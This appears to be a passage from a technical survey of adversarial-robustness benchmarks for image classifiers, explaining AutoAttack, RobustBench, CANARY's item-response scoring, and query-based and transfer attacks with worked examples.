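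In the ADP row, the black-box attack NATTACK outperformed all four white-box attacks, which signals that the white-box search failed. NATTACK left 2.4% of images correctly classified, while no white-box attack in the same test got below 12.2%. Each white-box attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least about one image in ten. One possible reason is that white-box BIM ran for 20 steps, while NATTACK could use 20,000 queries. A black-box attack also outperformed the white-box attacks on TRADES, by one percentage point.

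### Why random noise defeated the query attacks

RSE kept 79.7% accuracy under NES, but white-box BIM found adversarial examples for most images at the same budget, so NES missed many of them. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's random predictions, which make gradient estimates unreliable.

The model $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ from the introduction shows how large the effect can be. In this benchmark, NES moved the input by steps scaled by 0.001. At (0.3, 0.2), raising and lowering $x_1$ by 0.001 gives scores of 0.402 and 0.398, a difference of 0.004. Suppose the defence adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. The noise in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, 18 times the true difference, and the attacker gets the direction wrong almost half the time. Repeating the pair of queries 100 times and averaging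 reduces the noise to 0.007, still larger than the true difference.

White-box testers do not have this problem because they compute the gradient directly instead of estimating it from a tiny difference between two noisy scores. The gradient of each noisy copy of the model is still (2, −1). In a real network the noise also disturbs the gradient, but averaging over several copies mostly corrects this.

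A black-box attacker can also do better by taking larger steps. With steps of 0.1 instead of 0.001, the difference in the example is 0.4, so noise of 0.07 hardly matters. NATTACK samples far more widely than NES, which may be why it brought RSE down from 79.7% to 48.6% with the same access and query limit. RSE was therefore robust to NES and SPSA with very small steps, but not to score-based attacks in general.

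The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, where two randomised defences had the highest accuracy in most score-based and decision-based tests. Reducing the number of brightness levels, the rounding defence from the earlier example applied to photographs, also raised accuracy against query attacks above that of the undefended network. A tester should report that such defences make attacks harder, not that they make the model robust.

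### CANARY and item response theory

Two curves for each of many attacks, at four levels of access, are a lot to compare. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce such results to a score in *CANARY*. Their platform includes 15 white-box and 15 black-box attacks and computes 26 measures. These cover accuracy on clean images, how often an attack succeeds, how far it shifts the model's confidence, how much computation it needs, and how much a defence helps. The computation measures count forward and backward passes separately, which solves the problem of what unit to count queries in. The main experiment tested 15 standard ImageNet architectures with 12 white-box and 12 black-box attacks.

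To combine the results, Sun and colleagues used item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing. A raw exam mark depends on how hard the questions were, so IRT estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the models are the students and the attacks are the questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, gives the formula for attacks. In its simplest form, the probability that model $j$ resists attack $i$ is

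$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's robustness and $\beta_i$ is the attack's strength. (The full version also has a factor for how sharply each attack separates strong models from weak ones.) Rearranging gives $\theta_j - \beta_i = \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}$, the log-odds of resisting.

Suppose two models resist two attacks at these rates, with the log-odds in brackets:

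| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% (2) | 50% (0) |
| Model B | 73% (1) | 27% (−1) |

A's log-odds are 1 higher than B's against either attack, so $\theta_A - \theta_B = 1$. Each model's log-odds drop by 2 from attack 1 to attack 2, so attack 2 is stronger by 2. The log-odds determine only these differences, so the tester has to choose a zero point. If the tester sets the average attack strength to zero, attacks 1 and 2 have strengths −1 and 1, and models A and B have robustness 1 and 0.

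Now a third model, C, faces only attack 2 and resists it 50% of the time. B also averages 50% over both attacks, so their raw averages are equal. IRT gives C a robustness of 0 + 1 = 1, the same as A, because C achieved its 50% against the stronger attack. The method's main attraction is that it can compare models that faced different tests.

Real results fit less neatly and involve more unknowns, so CANARY estimates the unknowns by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts from a guess, proposes random changes to the robustness and strength values, and accepts or rejects each change based on how well the new values fit the results. It discards the early rounds and uses the rest for the estimate.

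### What a single score hides

IRT assumes that a single trait explains all of a model's results. In the example, A beats B by the same margin under both attacks. But PGD-AT's log-odds are 1.11 higher than RSE's under white-box BIM and 0.73 lower under NES, so no pair of robustness values can fit both results.

A fitting procedure will still return a pair. A simple average of the log-odds over BIM and NES puts PGD-AT ahead by 0.19. Adding SPSA, against which RSE kept 78.7% and PGD-AT 61.1%, puts RSE ahead by 0.16. SPSA is nearly the same attack as NES and fails against RSE for the same reason, so the average includes the same failure twice. This also breaks a second assumption of IRT, that results on different items are independent once the model's ability is known.

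CANARY's own results show how much a mixed score can conceal. Sun and colleagues published separate IRT scores for white-box and black-box attacks, on a scale from 0 (the weakest model) to 1 (the strongest):

| Model | White-box score | Black-box score | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (ViT) | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Of the 15 models, ViT ranked third against white-box attacks and eleventh against black-box attacks. ConvNeXt ranked tenth and fourth, respectively. The two are almost tied on the average, but the average would not help a developer who knows whether attackers will have the weights.

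Even the separate scores depend on more than the level of access. CANARY sets no common perturbation budget. It adjusts each attack until larger changes stop raising the misclassification rate, so that every attack performs at its best. On the ResNet model, black-box attacks made changes about seven times as large on average as white-box attacks, yet succeeded on only 49.9% of images, compared with 96.5% for white-box attacks. The two benchmarks also differ in their query limits. CANARY lists about 200 forward queries for SPSA, while Dong and colleagues allowed 20,000. *RoBIC* (2021), another benchmark for image classifiers, gives such unstated settings as the reason for the cliché that no two papers report the same figures for the same attack, model and images.

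Plain averages have the same weakness as IRT scores. Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, rated each defence by its average over attacks when it should have used the most effective attack. The Tsinghua results support this objection. Over the 11 ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, RSE averages 51% accuracy and Convex, a defence trained to allow proofs of robustness, averages 44%. Under the most effective attack on each, RSE's accuracy falls to 23.5% and Convex's to 32.9%. The second comparison is the relevant one for security because an attacker will use the attack that works.

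### Twenty-three measures instead of one

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) instead keeps 23 measures separate. Some describe the test data, such as how much of the network's range of internal activity the test images exercise and how visible the changes to the images are. Others describe the model, including its accuracy under attack, confidence in wrong answers, tolerance of snow and blur, and the distance between inputs and its decision boundary.

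The framework classes every measure as white-box or black-box, so a tester can see which ones work without the weights. This classification is sometimes too strict. To measure "empirical boundary distance", a tester moves an image in random directions until the prediction changes. This requires only the model's predicted labels, but the framework classes it as white-box.

Its results for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network varied widely, even between attacks with the same access. The network had 78.7% accuracy on clean images and 34.5% under AutoAttack. With scores only, NATTACK reduced it to 35.8%, while SPSA left it at 71.9%. A transfer attack left it at 77.1%. The decision-based Boundary attack, which uses only predicted labels, gave 0.0% for this network and for every other CIFAR-10 model in the comparison. The count probably included successful changes of any size, since the Boundary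 attack doesn't limit the size of its changes, so the result probably doesn't mean that labels are more useful to an attacker than gradients.

Guo and colleagues warn that transfer attacks are a poor indicator of robustness, especially on large datasets. Under their ℓ∞ transfer attack on ImageNet, the undefended network looked much more robust than an adversarially trained one, keeping 70.6% accuracy compared with 26.6%. White-box PGD reversed the order, reducing their accuracies to 0.0% and 5.5% respectively.

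### What later work kept

The Tsinghua group kept the robustness curves and used them to compare 55 ImageNet models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Two published studies had disagreed over whether Transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and the group attributed this to the studies' different budgets. The group dropped the score-based and decision-based attacks and added tests on naturally unusual images, such as sketches and objects seen from odd viewpoints. *RobustBench* (2020) ran one fixed combination of white-box and black-box attacks on every model instead of reporting separate results for each level of access.

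IRT has been used more with language models, where running a full set of safety tests on every model is expensive. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) lists it among the methods for shortening such test sets. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated the difficulty of benchmark questions from 12 models, then repeated the estimate 12 times, leaving out a different model each time, and found the difficulties stable. The same check would suit attack scores in a robustness benchmark, where leaving out a randomised model such as RSE could noticeably change the estimated strength of NES. Stanford AIMS Lab also describes a version of IRT with two traits per model, one for ordinary accuracy and one for robustness. Separate traits for white-box and black-box robustness would be a natural extension, since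 a model like RSE could then be strong on one and weak on the other.

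## AutoAttack and RobustBench: one fixed set of attacks for every model

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Three of the attacks use the model's gradients, and the fourth uses only its output scores. AutoAttack dates from 2020. By then, outside researchers had shown that many published defences had done well in white-box tests because the attacks used were weak.

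### The evidence from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference, the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. The developers of each had argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Of the seven defences that masked their gradients, the researchers broke six completely and one partly. They traced the masking to three causes:

- a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding;
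- randomness, which changes the gradient from run to run;
- a long loop of computation before the classifier, through which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

Thermometer encoding is one defense with a missing derivative. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes only in jumps, and its gradient is zero in between. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. In the same paper, adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, a warning sign because a transfer attack had beaten the white-box one. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. A model trained adversarially without the encoding kept 47% accuracy.

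Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) retested five defences in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Where gradients were missing or useless, they used SPSA, the score-based attack that later revealed the weakness of the Laplacian classifier of Yadav and colleagues. The table gives accuracies before and after the stronger attacks.

| Defence | Data | Before | After | Retested by |
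|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | Athalye |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye |
| Image transformations (strongest version) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | Athalye |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Uesato |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye |
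| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | Uesato |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | Uesato |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | Uesato |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 47% | Uesato |

PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to nudge an image back towards the training data before classifying it, appears twice. Its two starting figures are 29 points apart because they come from different attacks and set-ups, but the two teams' figures after the stronger attacks are nearly the same.

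SPSA was necessary only for PixelDefend and JPEG compression. The guided denoiser, a network that cleans the image before classification, has usable gradients. It had won a competition in which it faced more than 100 black-box attacks. Its developers also reported a white-box test, but they had built that attack on the classifier without the denoiser and then transferred the results. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through both networks together, accuracy fell from 75% to zero.

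Adversarial training remained effective, with 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. Only 0.2% of images had an adversarial example that SPSA found and PGD missed.

### Auto-PGD and its step-size rule

Guidelines for testing defences existed by 2019, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow them could evaluate their defences incorrectly. Croce and Hein attributed these errors to hand-tuning, because a tester has to choose PGD's step size and loss for every new defence, and a bad choice makes the defence look more robust than it is. AutoAttack therefore keeps all its settings fixed across models and datasets.

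Auto-PGD, which makes up half of AutoAttack, starts with a step size $\eta$ of $2\varepsilon$. One such step can carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each update also keeps some of the previous movement:

$$z = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big), \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z-x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t-x^{t-1})\big).$$

The program then checks its own progress at set points. In a run of 100 iterations these fall after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the checks become more frequent as the search narrows. At each check it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

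- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last check, and the best loss has not improved since.

At the first check, for example, the attack halves the step size if 16 of the 22 steps succeeded, but not if 17 did. It then resumes the search from the best point so far. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and can fall to 8/255, 4/255 and so on, but it stays large while the search is still making progress.

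### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The step-size rule can't help if the loss has no gradient. The overconfident ballot classifiers had this problem with cross-entropy. A developer can cause it in any network by multiplying all the logits (the raw class scores) by a large number, which doesn't change the network's answers.

Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

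$$\operatorname{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{s_1 - s_3}.$$

Here $c$ is the correct class's logit, $w$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. The loss is negative when the correct class has the highest logit and positive when a wrong class does. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the loss, because the factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels within each difference.

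Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. With logits of 500, 300 and 100 it is −200/400, which is still −0.5. The probability of the correct class, meanwhile, goes from about 0.87 to a value that a computer stores as exactly 1, and the cross-entropy gradient disappears. (The formula needs a third class, so it would not have worked on the ballot networks, which had two.)

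The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 models that Croce and Hein tested under ℓ∞, the most reliable version of ordinary PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD left 54.00% with the same loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with a targeted version of DLR. Each targeted run aims at a different wrong class, chosen from those the model scores highest on the original image.

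### FAB and Square Attack

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. It uses gradients of the logits to build a flat approximation of the boundary between the correct class and a target class, then moves towards it. On the two-input model $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$, the boundary is flat, so the approximation is exact and FAB goes straight to the nearest boundary point, about (0.167, 0.333), at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.133. AutoAttack counts a FAB result as a success if the perturbation fits within the budget. Like the DLR attack, FAB runs against nine target classes.

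Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, needs only the scores. It doesn't estimate a gradient. Under ℓ∞ it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each stripe's colour channels up or down by the full budget $\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position, and choose a new shift of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ for each colour channel inside it.
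3. Query the model. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the best wrong class, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the answer flips or the queries run out.

With the ImageNet settings, the first square measures 50 by 50 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters process small square patches, because a square change completely fills more of those patches than any other shape of the same area. An experiment on ResNet-50 supports this. At a budget of 0.05, Square Attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when the researchers scattered the same number of changes over random pixels, with a random sign for each. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half the images.

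### How the four results combine

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This is the minimum over attacks in the introduction's formula for $\operatorname{RA}_A$. RobustBench runs the attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which all previous attacks failed. An image for which all four fail requires 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes for Auto-PGD, 900 iterations of FAB and 5,000 forward queries for Square Attack.

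The table shows five CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein's tests, each named after the first author of the paper that proposed it. The budget is 8/255 or very close to it, and the figures are percentages of images still classified correctly.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
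| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss barely lowers the accuracy of the Atzmon and Pang models, FAB finds no adversarial examples for the Xiao model, and Square Attack is weak on the Chan model. Auto-PGD with DLR loss is the most dependable attack, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any of the 49 deterministic models in the study. The other three attacks have worst shortfalls of between 59 and 89 points.

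### Why a white-box test includes a black-box attack

Square Attack doesn't use a model's weights, but a tester who has them can still run it. According to *RobustBench*, Square Attack lowered the Xiao model's robust accuracy by more than 10 points after the three gradient attacks had finished. A tester who used only gradient attacks would have recorded at least 28.5% instead of 18.50%. Square Attack alone would have left robust accuracy at 20.44%, so the gradient attacks broke a further 1.94% of the images.

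Andriushchenko and colleagues report a larger gap on Mądry's network for handwritten digits. They tested the network, which was trained against ℓ∞ changes, with ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5. One run of PGD left 69.2% accuracy, and 100 runs from random starting points left 36.0%. A single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. SignHunter, another score-based attack, left 94.9%, so a tester can't rely on just any black-box attack to catch masked gradients.

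Square Attack works despite masking because it never makes tiny changes. On the rounding defence from the introduction, it would start at one of the four corners of the allowed region. If that corner doesn't flip the answer, the attack can reach the one that does by changing at most two signs. Each change lowers the score, so the search keeps it.

AutoAttack still measures white-box robustness. The Mądry model's accuracy was 53.10% under Square Attack alone and 44.04% under the full set of attacks. The first figure gives some indication of the model's robustness to an attacker who sees only its output scores, but the leaderboard lists only the combined figure.

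### The re-evaluation of more than 50 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models and several randomised ones from 35 papers. For all but one of the deterministic models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models, and one digit classifier's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from 180 restarts of PGD with 200 iterations each.

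The most robust models were variants of adversarial training. Several defences reported to beat the original version of adversarial training were considerably weaker than it. On this evidence, a fixed test run without knowledge of the defence was more reliable than most developers' tests of their own defences.

### RobustBench's entry rules and warnings

RobustBench turned this re-evaluation into a permanent leaderboard. It accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions:

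- their gradients are not zero in general;
- they give the same output each time for the same input;
- they do not run an optimisation loop before answering.

The conditions match the three causes of masking that Athalye and colleagues identified, so thermometer encoding, random resizing and PixelDefend would be ineligible. RSE, the noisy network that did well against query attacks in the Tsinghua benchmark, would also be ineligible.

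Developers must also have a public paper and share the trained model with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack. A model can appear temporarily without being shared, but the leaderboard marks its result as unverified. The budgets are fixed at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet.

AutoAttack warns the user when a model breaks one of the conditions. It gives another warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, a much stricter threshold than the 15 points in Auto-ART's gap test. Because Square Attack runs only on the inputs that the gradient attacks failed to break, the drop shows up even if both kinds of attack would give the same average accuracy on the full test set. The maintainers added this warning after a test of the Xiao model, in which increasing Square Attack's random starts from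 one to 30 lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. When *RobustBench* came out, that model was the only entry with the warning.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, lists the leaderboard positions of several models and retests them with a shortened AutoAttack. These are the models in first place under ℓ∞:

| Data and budget | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy in Wang's test |
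|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 73.6% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.5% | 58.3% |

Wang estimates that the shortened test gives scores about 0.5 points above the official ones, which would put the CIFAR-10 leader at roughly 73.6%. The best score in 2021 was 66.56%, so it has risen about 7 points in five years. The CIFAR-10 leader took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train, and it still misclassifies about a quarter of images under changes that people can hardly see.

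The leaderboard has no ordinary, undefended models for comparison. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds them and finds that recent robust models have come closer to ordinary ones in clean accuracy but still trail them substantially, especially on CIFAR-100.

### Objections to a fixed set

The four attacks are public, so a developer can keep adjusting a defence until all of them fail. To address this, the RobustBench maintainers welcome outside results, including those from adaptive attacks (attacks designed for one particular defence), and publish the lowest known accuracy beside AutoAttack's own. For the top model of 2021, the lowest known accuracy was 66.56%, and AutoAttack's figure was 66.58%. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not the ultimate attack.

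This reply is only partly convincing. The 0.2-point warning depends on Square Attack succeeding where gradient-based attacks fail, so a defence that stops all four attacks triggers no warning. Outside testers are also scarce. *RobustBench* says that RobustML, an earlier site that relied entirely on submitted evaluations, did not receive them often enough. The entry rules probably do more to prevent overfitting than the call for volunteers, because they rule out the easiest ways of making standard attacks fail.

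But the rules also exclude defences that might work. The maintainers acknowledge this, but prefer reliable figures for some models to inflated figures for all. They promise to relax the rules once a dependable standard test exists. Croce and Hein had already tried one for random defences. They averaged 20 gradients per step, evaluated each change in Square Attack by its average effect over 20 queries, and dropped FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. All three models they attacked with averaged gradients had lower robust accuracy than in the original papers, and one fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. *RobustBench* still considers averaging insufficient for some random defences, and notes that robust accuracy has a different meaning when a model's answer to the same image can change.

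For defences with non-differentiable steps, the developer again faces the problem of devising a test. Wang proposes a new final layer that compares an image with a typical example of each class, built partly from the model's own hard predictions for the current batch of images. Because these predictions change in jumps, Wang runs Auto-PGD on two smoother surrogates, tries the resulting images on the real model, and adds Square Attack. Under this test, the layer raises the CIFAR-10 leader's robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%. However, the Auto-PGD part is in effect a transfer attack, so some adversarial examples that fool the surrogates may fail on the real model. The 2.3-point gain is also small compared with the 11 points that the Xiao model lost under extra runs of Square Attack.

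The most practical objection is the amount of computation required. Wang left out FAB, cut Auto-PGD from 100 steps to 40, and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang omitted FAB on the grounds that it poses no threat to these models, and the Mądry row above supports that for ordinary adversarial training. But FAB was the strongest single attack on a few of the models that Croce and Hein tested, and a tester can't know beforehand whether the same will be true of a new model.

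Shortened tests can also change the ranking. Drawing 2,500 images from 10,000 would by itself typically shift a score of 74% by about 0.8 points in either direction, which is more than the 0.7 points between the two best CIFAR-10 models in 2021. In Wang's ImageNet test, the leaderboard's sixth-place model scored 58.5%, slightly more than the first-place model. Comparisons within one paper are safer because all the models are tested on the same images with the same attacks, but the resulting scores are not comparable with official ones.

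### SDM, a proposed replacement for Auto-PGD

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, argue that attacks based on cross-entropy pursue the wrong goal. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, but an attack succeeds when some wrong class overtakes it. They give two changed versions of one image as an example:

| | Correct class | Best wrong class | Cross-entropy loss | Result |
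|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Attack fails |
| Version 2 | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Attack succeeds |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can end on an image that the model still classifies correctly, because that image has a higher loss than one the model misclassifies. On one ResNet-18, Liu and colleagues found 190 images on which PGD failed and the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded, even though PGD reached a higher loss on average.

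SDM (sequential difference maximization) first lowers the probability of the correct class. In later stages, it widens the top wrong class's lead over the correct class while pushing down the other wrong classes, one rank at a time. It then repeats the cycle from where it stopped.

On ResNet-34 networks under ℓ∞, SDM's success rate was 4.2 to 4.5 points higher than Auto-PGD's, depending on the dataset. That comparison makes SDM look better than it is, because AutoAttack already uses the DLR loss to correct the same fault in cross-entropy. SDM alone was 0.25 points weaker than the full AutoAttack set on average over eight CIFAR models, but needed only 15–20% of the computation. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM made AutoAttack 0.41 points stronger.

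The saving was greater on ImageNet. For the Swin-L model at the top of the leaderboard, AutoAttack took 112 hours on one graphics processor and SDM took 3. AutoAttack left 29.5% accuracy and SDM 29.7%. (Both figures are about half the model's leaderboard score because the budget here was 8/255, twice the official one.)

On a CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, AutoAttack succeeded on 58.70% of images, SDM alone on 58.79%, and the combined set on 59.02%. The network shows no sign of masking its gradients and meets all of RobustBench's conditions, yet AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 0.3% of the images. This error is tiny compared with those of 2018, but it is nearly half the gap between the two best models of 2021.

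SDM has weaknesses that the DLR loss does not. The user must choose the number of cycles, stages and steps, and Liu and colleagues found good values by trial and error on a few networks. SDM's losses also use probabilities instead of logits. If a network's probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0, their gradients are zero, and SDM should get stuck as cross-entropy does. A developer could therefore make SDM fail by multiplying the logits by 100. The modified set would still include FAB, which works from the logits, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and these could still find adversarial examples for such a model.

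## BlackboxBench and TransferBench: testing without access to the model's insides

A tester without a model's weights can run only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square Attack, and only if the model returns scores. More than a hundred other black-box attacks exist, but researchers have often tested them on different models and with different information about the target. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) and *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) test many of them under common conditions. The attacks differ mainly in what they use in place of the target's gradient: changes in score, changes in label, the gradients of other models, or a mixture.

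### Gradient estimates from scores

The simplest estimate tests one input value at a time. If $e_i$ is a change to value $i$ alone and $h$ is a small step, then

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{P(y\,|\,x+he_i) - P(y\,|\,x-he_i)}{2h}.$$

Estimating the gradient takes two queries for each value in the image. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at each step.

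Ilyas and colleagues instead change all the values at once in random directions, using the formula in the introduction. For example, with the two-input model $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ at (0.3, 0.2) and a noise scale of 0.1, adding and subtracting the direction (1, 0.5) gives scores of 0.55 and 0.25. The resulting gradient estimate is (1.5, 0.75), which has the wrong sign for $x_2$. The direction (−0.5, 1) gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 and an estimate of (1, −2). The average of the two estimates is (1.25, −0.625), which points in the same direction as the true gradient, (2, −1).

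The match is exact because the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, and there are as many directions as inputs. With a few dozen directions and 268,203 inputs, the estimate is rough, but it is often good enough for PGD. The whole attack took a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to compute one gradient pixel by pixel.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that works without estimating the gradient. It picks a random direction from a fixed set of perpendicular ones, tries adding it to the input and then subtracting it, and keeps the change if it helps the attack. The code is under 20 lines.

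### Following the boundary with labels

When the model returns only a label, a small change to the input usually gives the attacker no difference in output to measure, except at the decision boundary. Most label-only attacks therefore find the boundary by binary search and then estimate a gradient there, as *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes. They try to get as close as possible to the original input while keeping the label wrong.

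On the two-input model, suppose the attacker starts from (0, 0.8), where the answer is "no", and searches along the straight line back to (0.3, 0.2). Ten queries, each halving the remaining stretch, locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length. The crossing is at (0.2, 0.4), an ℓ2 distance of 0.224 from the original. (The smallest possible distance is 0.179.)

The attacker then tries small steps from the crossing. A step along (1, 0.5) gives "yes" and a step along (−0.5, 1) gives "no". Adding the first direction and subtracting the second gives (1.5, −0.5), which is within about 8 degrees of the true gradient. The attacker moves 0.1 in the opposite direction, further into the "no" region, and runs another binary search towards the original. The distance falls to 0.195, and further rounds can reduce it more. HopSkipJump follows this pattern, while the Boundary attack takes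 random steps and keeps the ones that stay misclassified. Label-only attacks need many queries because each query returns only a yes or no.

### Surrogates and hybrids

A transfer attack depends on how closely the surrogate's gradient matches the target's. Suppose the surrogate has weights (2, 0.5) and the target has weights (2, −1). At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16, PGD on the surrogate lowers both inputs and ends at (0.14, 0.04). The target's score there is 0.24, so the attack fails. Averaging this surrogate with another whose weights are (2, −1.5) gives (2, −0.5). Both signs now match the target's, and the attack reaches (0.14, 0.36), where the target's prediction flips.

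Averaging the outputs of several surrogates is the standard method. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to improve on it by looking for adversarial examples that lie in a flat part of the loss and close to each surrogate's optimum. They reasoned that such examples exploit a weakness the models share.

Transfer is much harder when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. According to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), one common transfer attack fooled models on up to 87.9% of images when any wrong answer counted, but on at most about 20% when it had to produce a chosen one. Transfer is also harder when the target model is robust. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), adversarial examples made on five surrogates fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network 63.5% of the time and a robust one 9.5%.

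Hybrid attacks combine surrogates with queries. Some use the surrogate to give a query attack a better starting point or better directions to try. Others use the target's outputs to retrain the surrogates or change their weights in the average. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* presents BASES, which adjusts the weights of 20 surrogates, so it searches over 20 numbers instead of hundreds of thousands of pixel values. The paper reports successful targeted attacks with three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than earlier methods.

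### What 164 attacks assume about the attacker

Suya and colleagues sorted the 164 attacks in their survey by what each assumes the attacker has:

- query access: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt;
- feedback: whether a query returns a label, the top-k scores or all the scores;
- data quality: whether the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data completely, partly or not at all;
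- data quantity: whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

Using a downloaded surrogate model counts as having data of the same quality as the surrogate's training set. Someone who uses one ImageNet classifier to attack another therefore assumes complete overlap between the attacker's data and the target's training data, even if they have no images themselves.

The survey found no published attack for 12 of the 24 possible combinations of the four properties. Nobody had studied an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, which Suya and colleagues consider perhaps the most realistic case. Only one attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, was designed for top-k scores, although most commercial services return them.

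Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to the case where the attacker sees only the top label and its score. The adapted attack clearly beat the one by Ilyas and colleagues but mostly lost to SignFlip, the label-only attack from the introduction. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that used all the scores almost always succeeded. Seeing even one score should help an attacker, so top-k attacks can probably be improved, and a service that looks robust to the current ones may be vulnerable to better ones.

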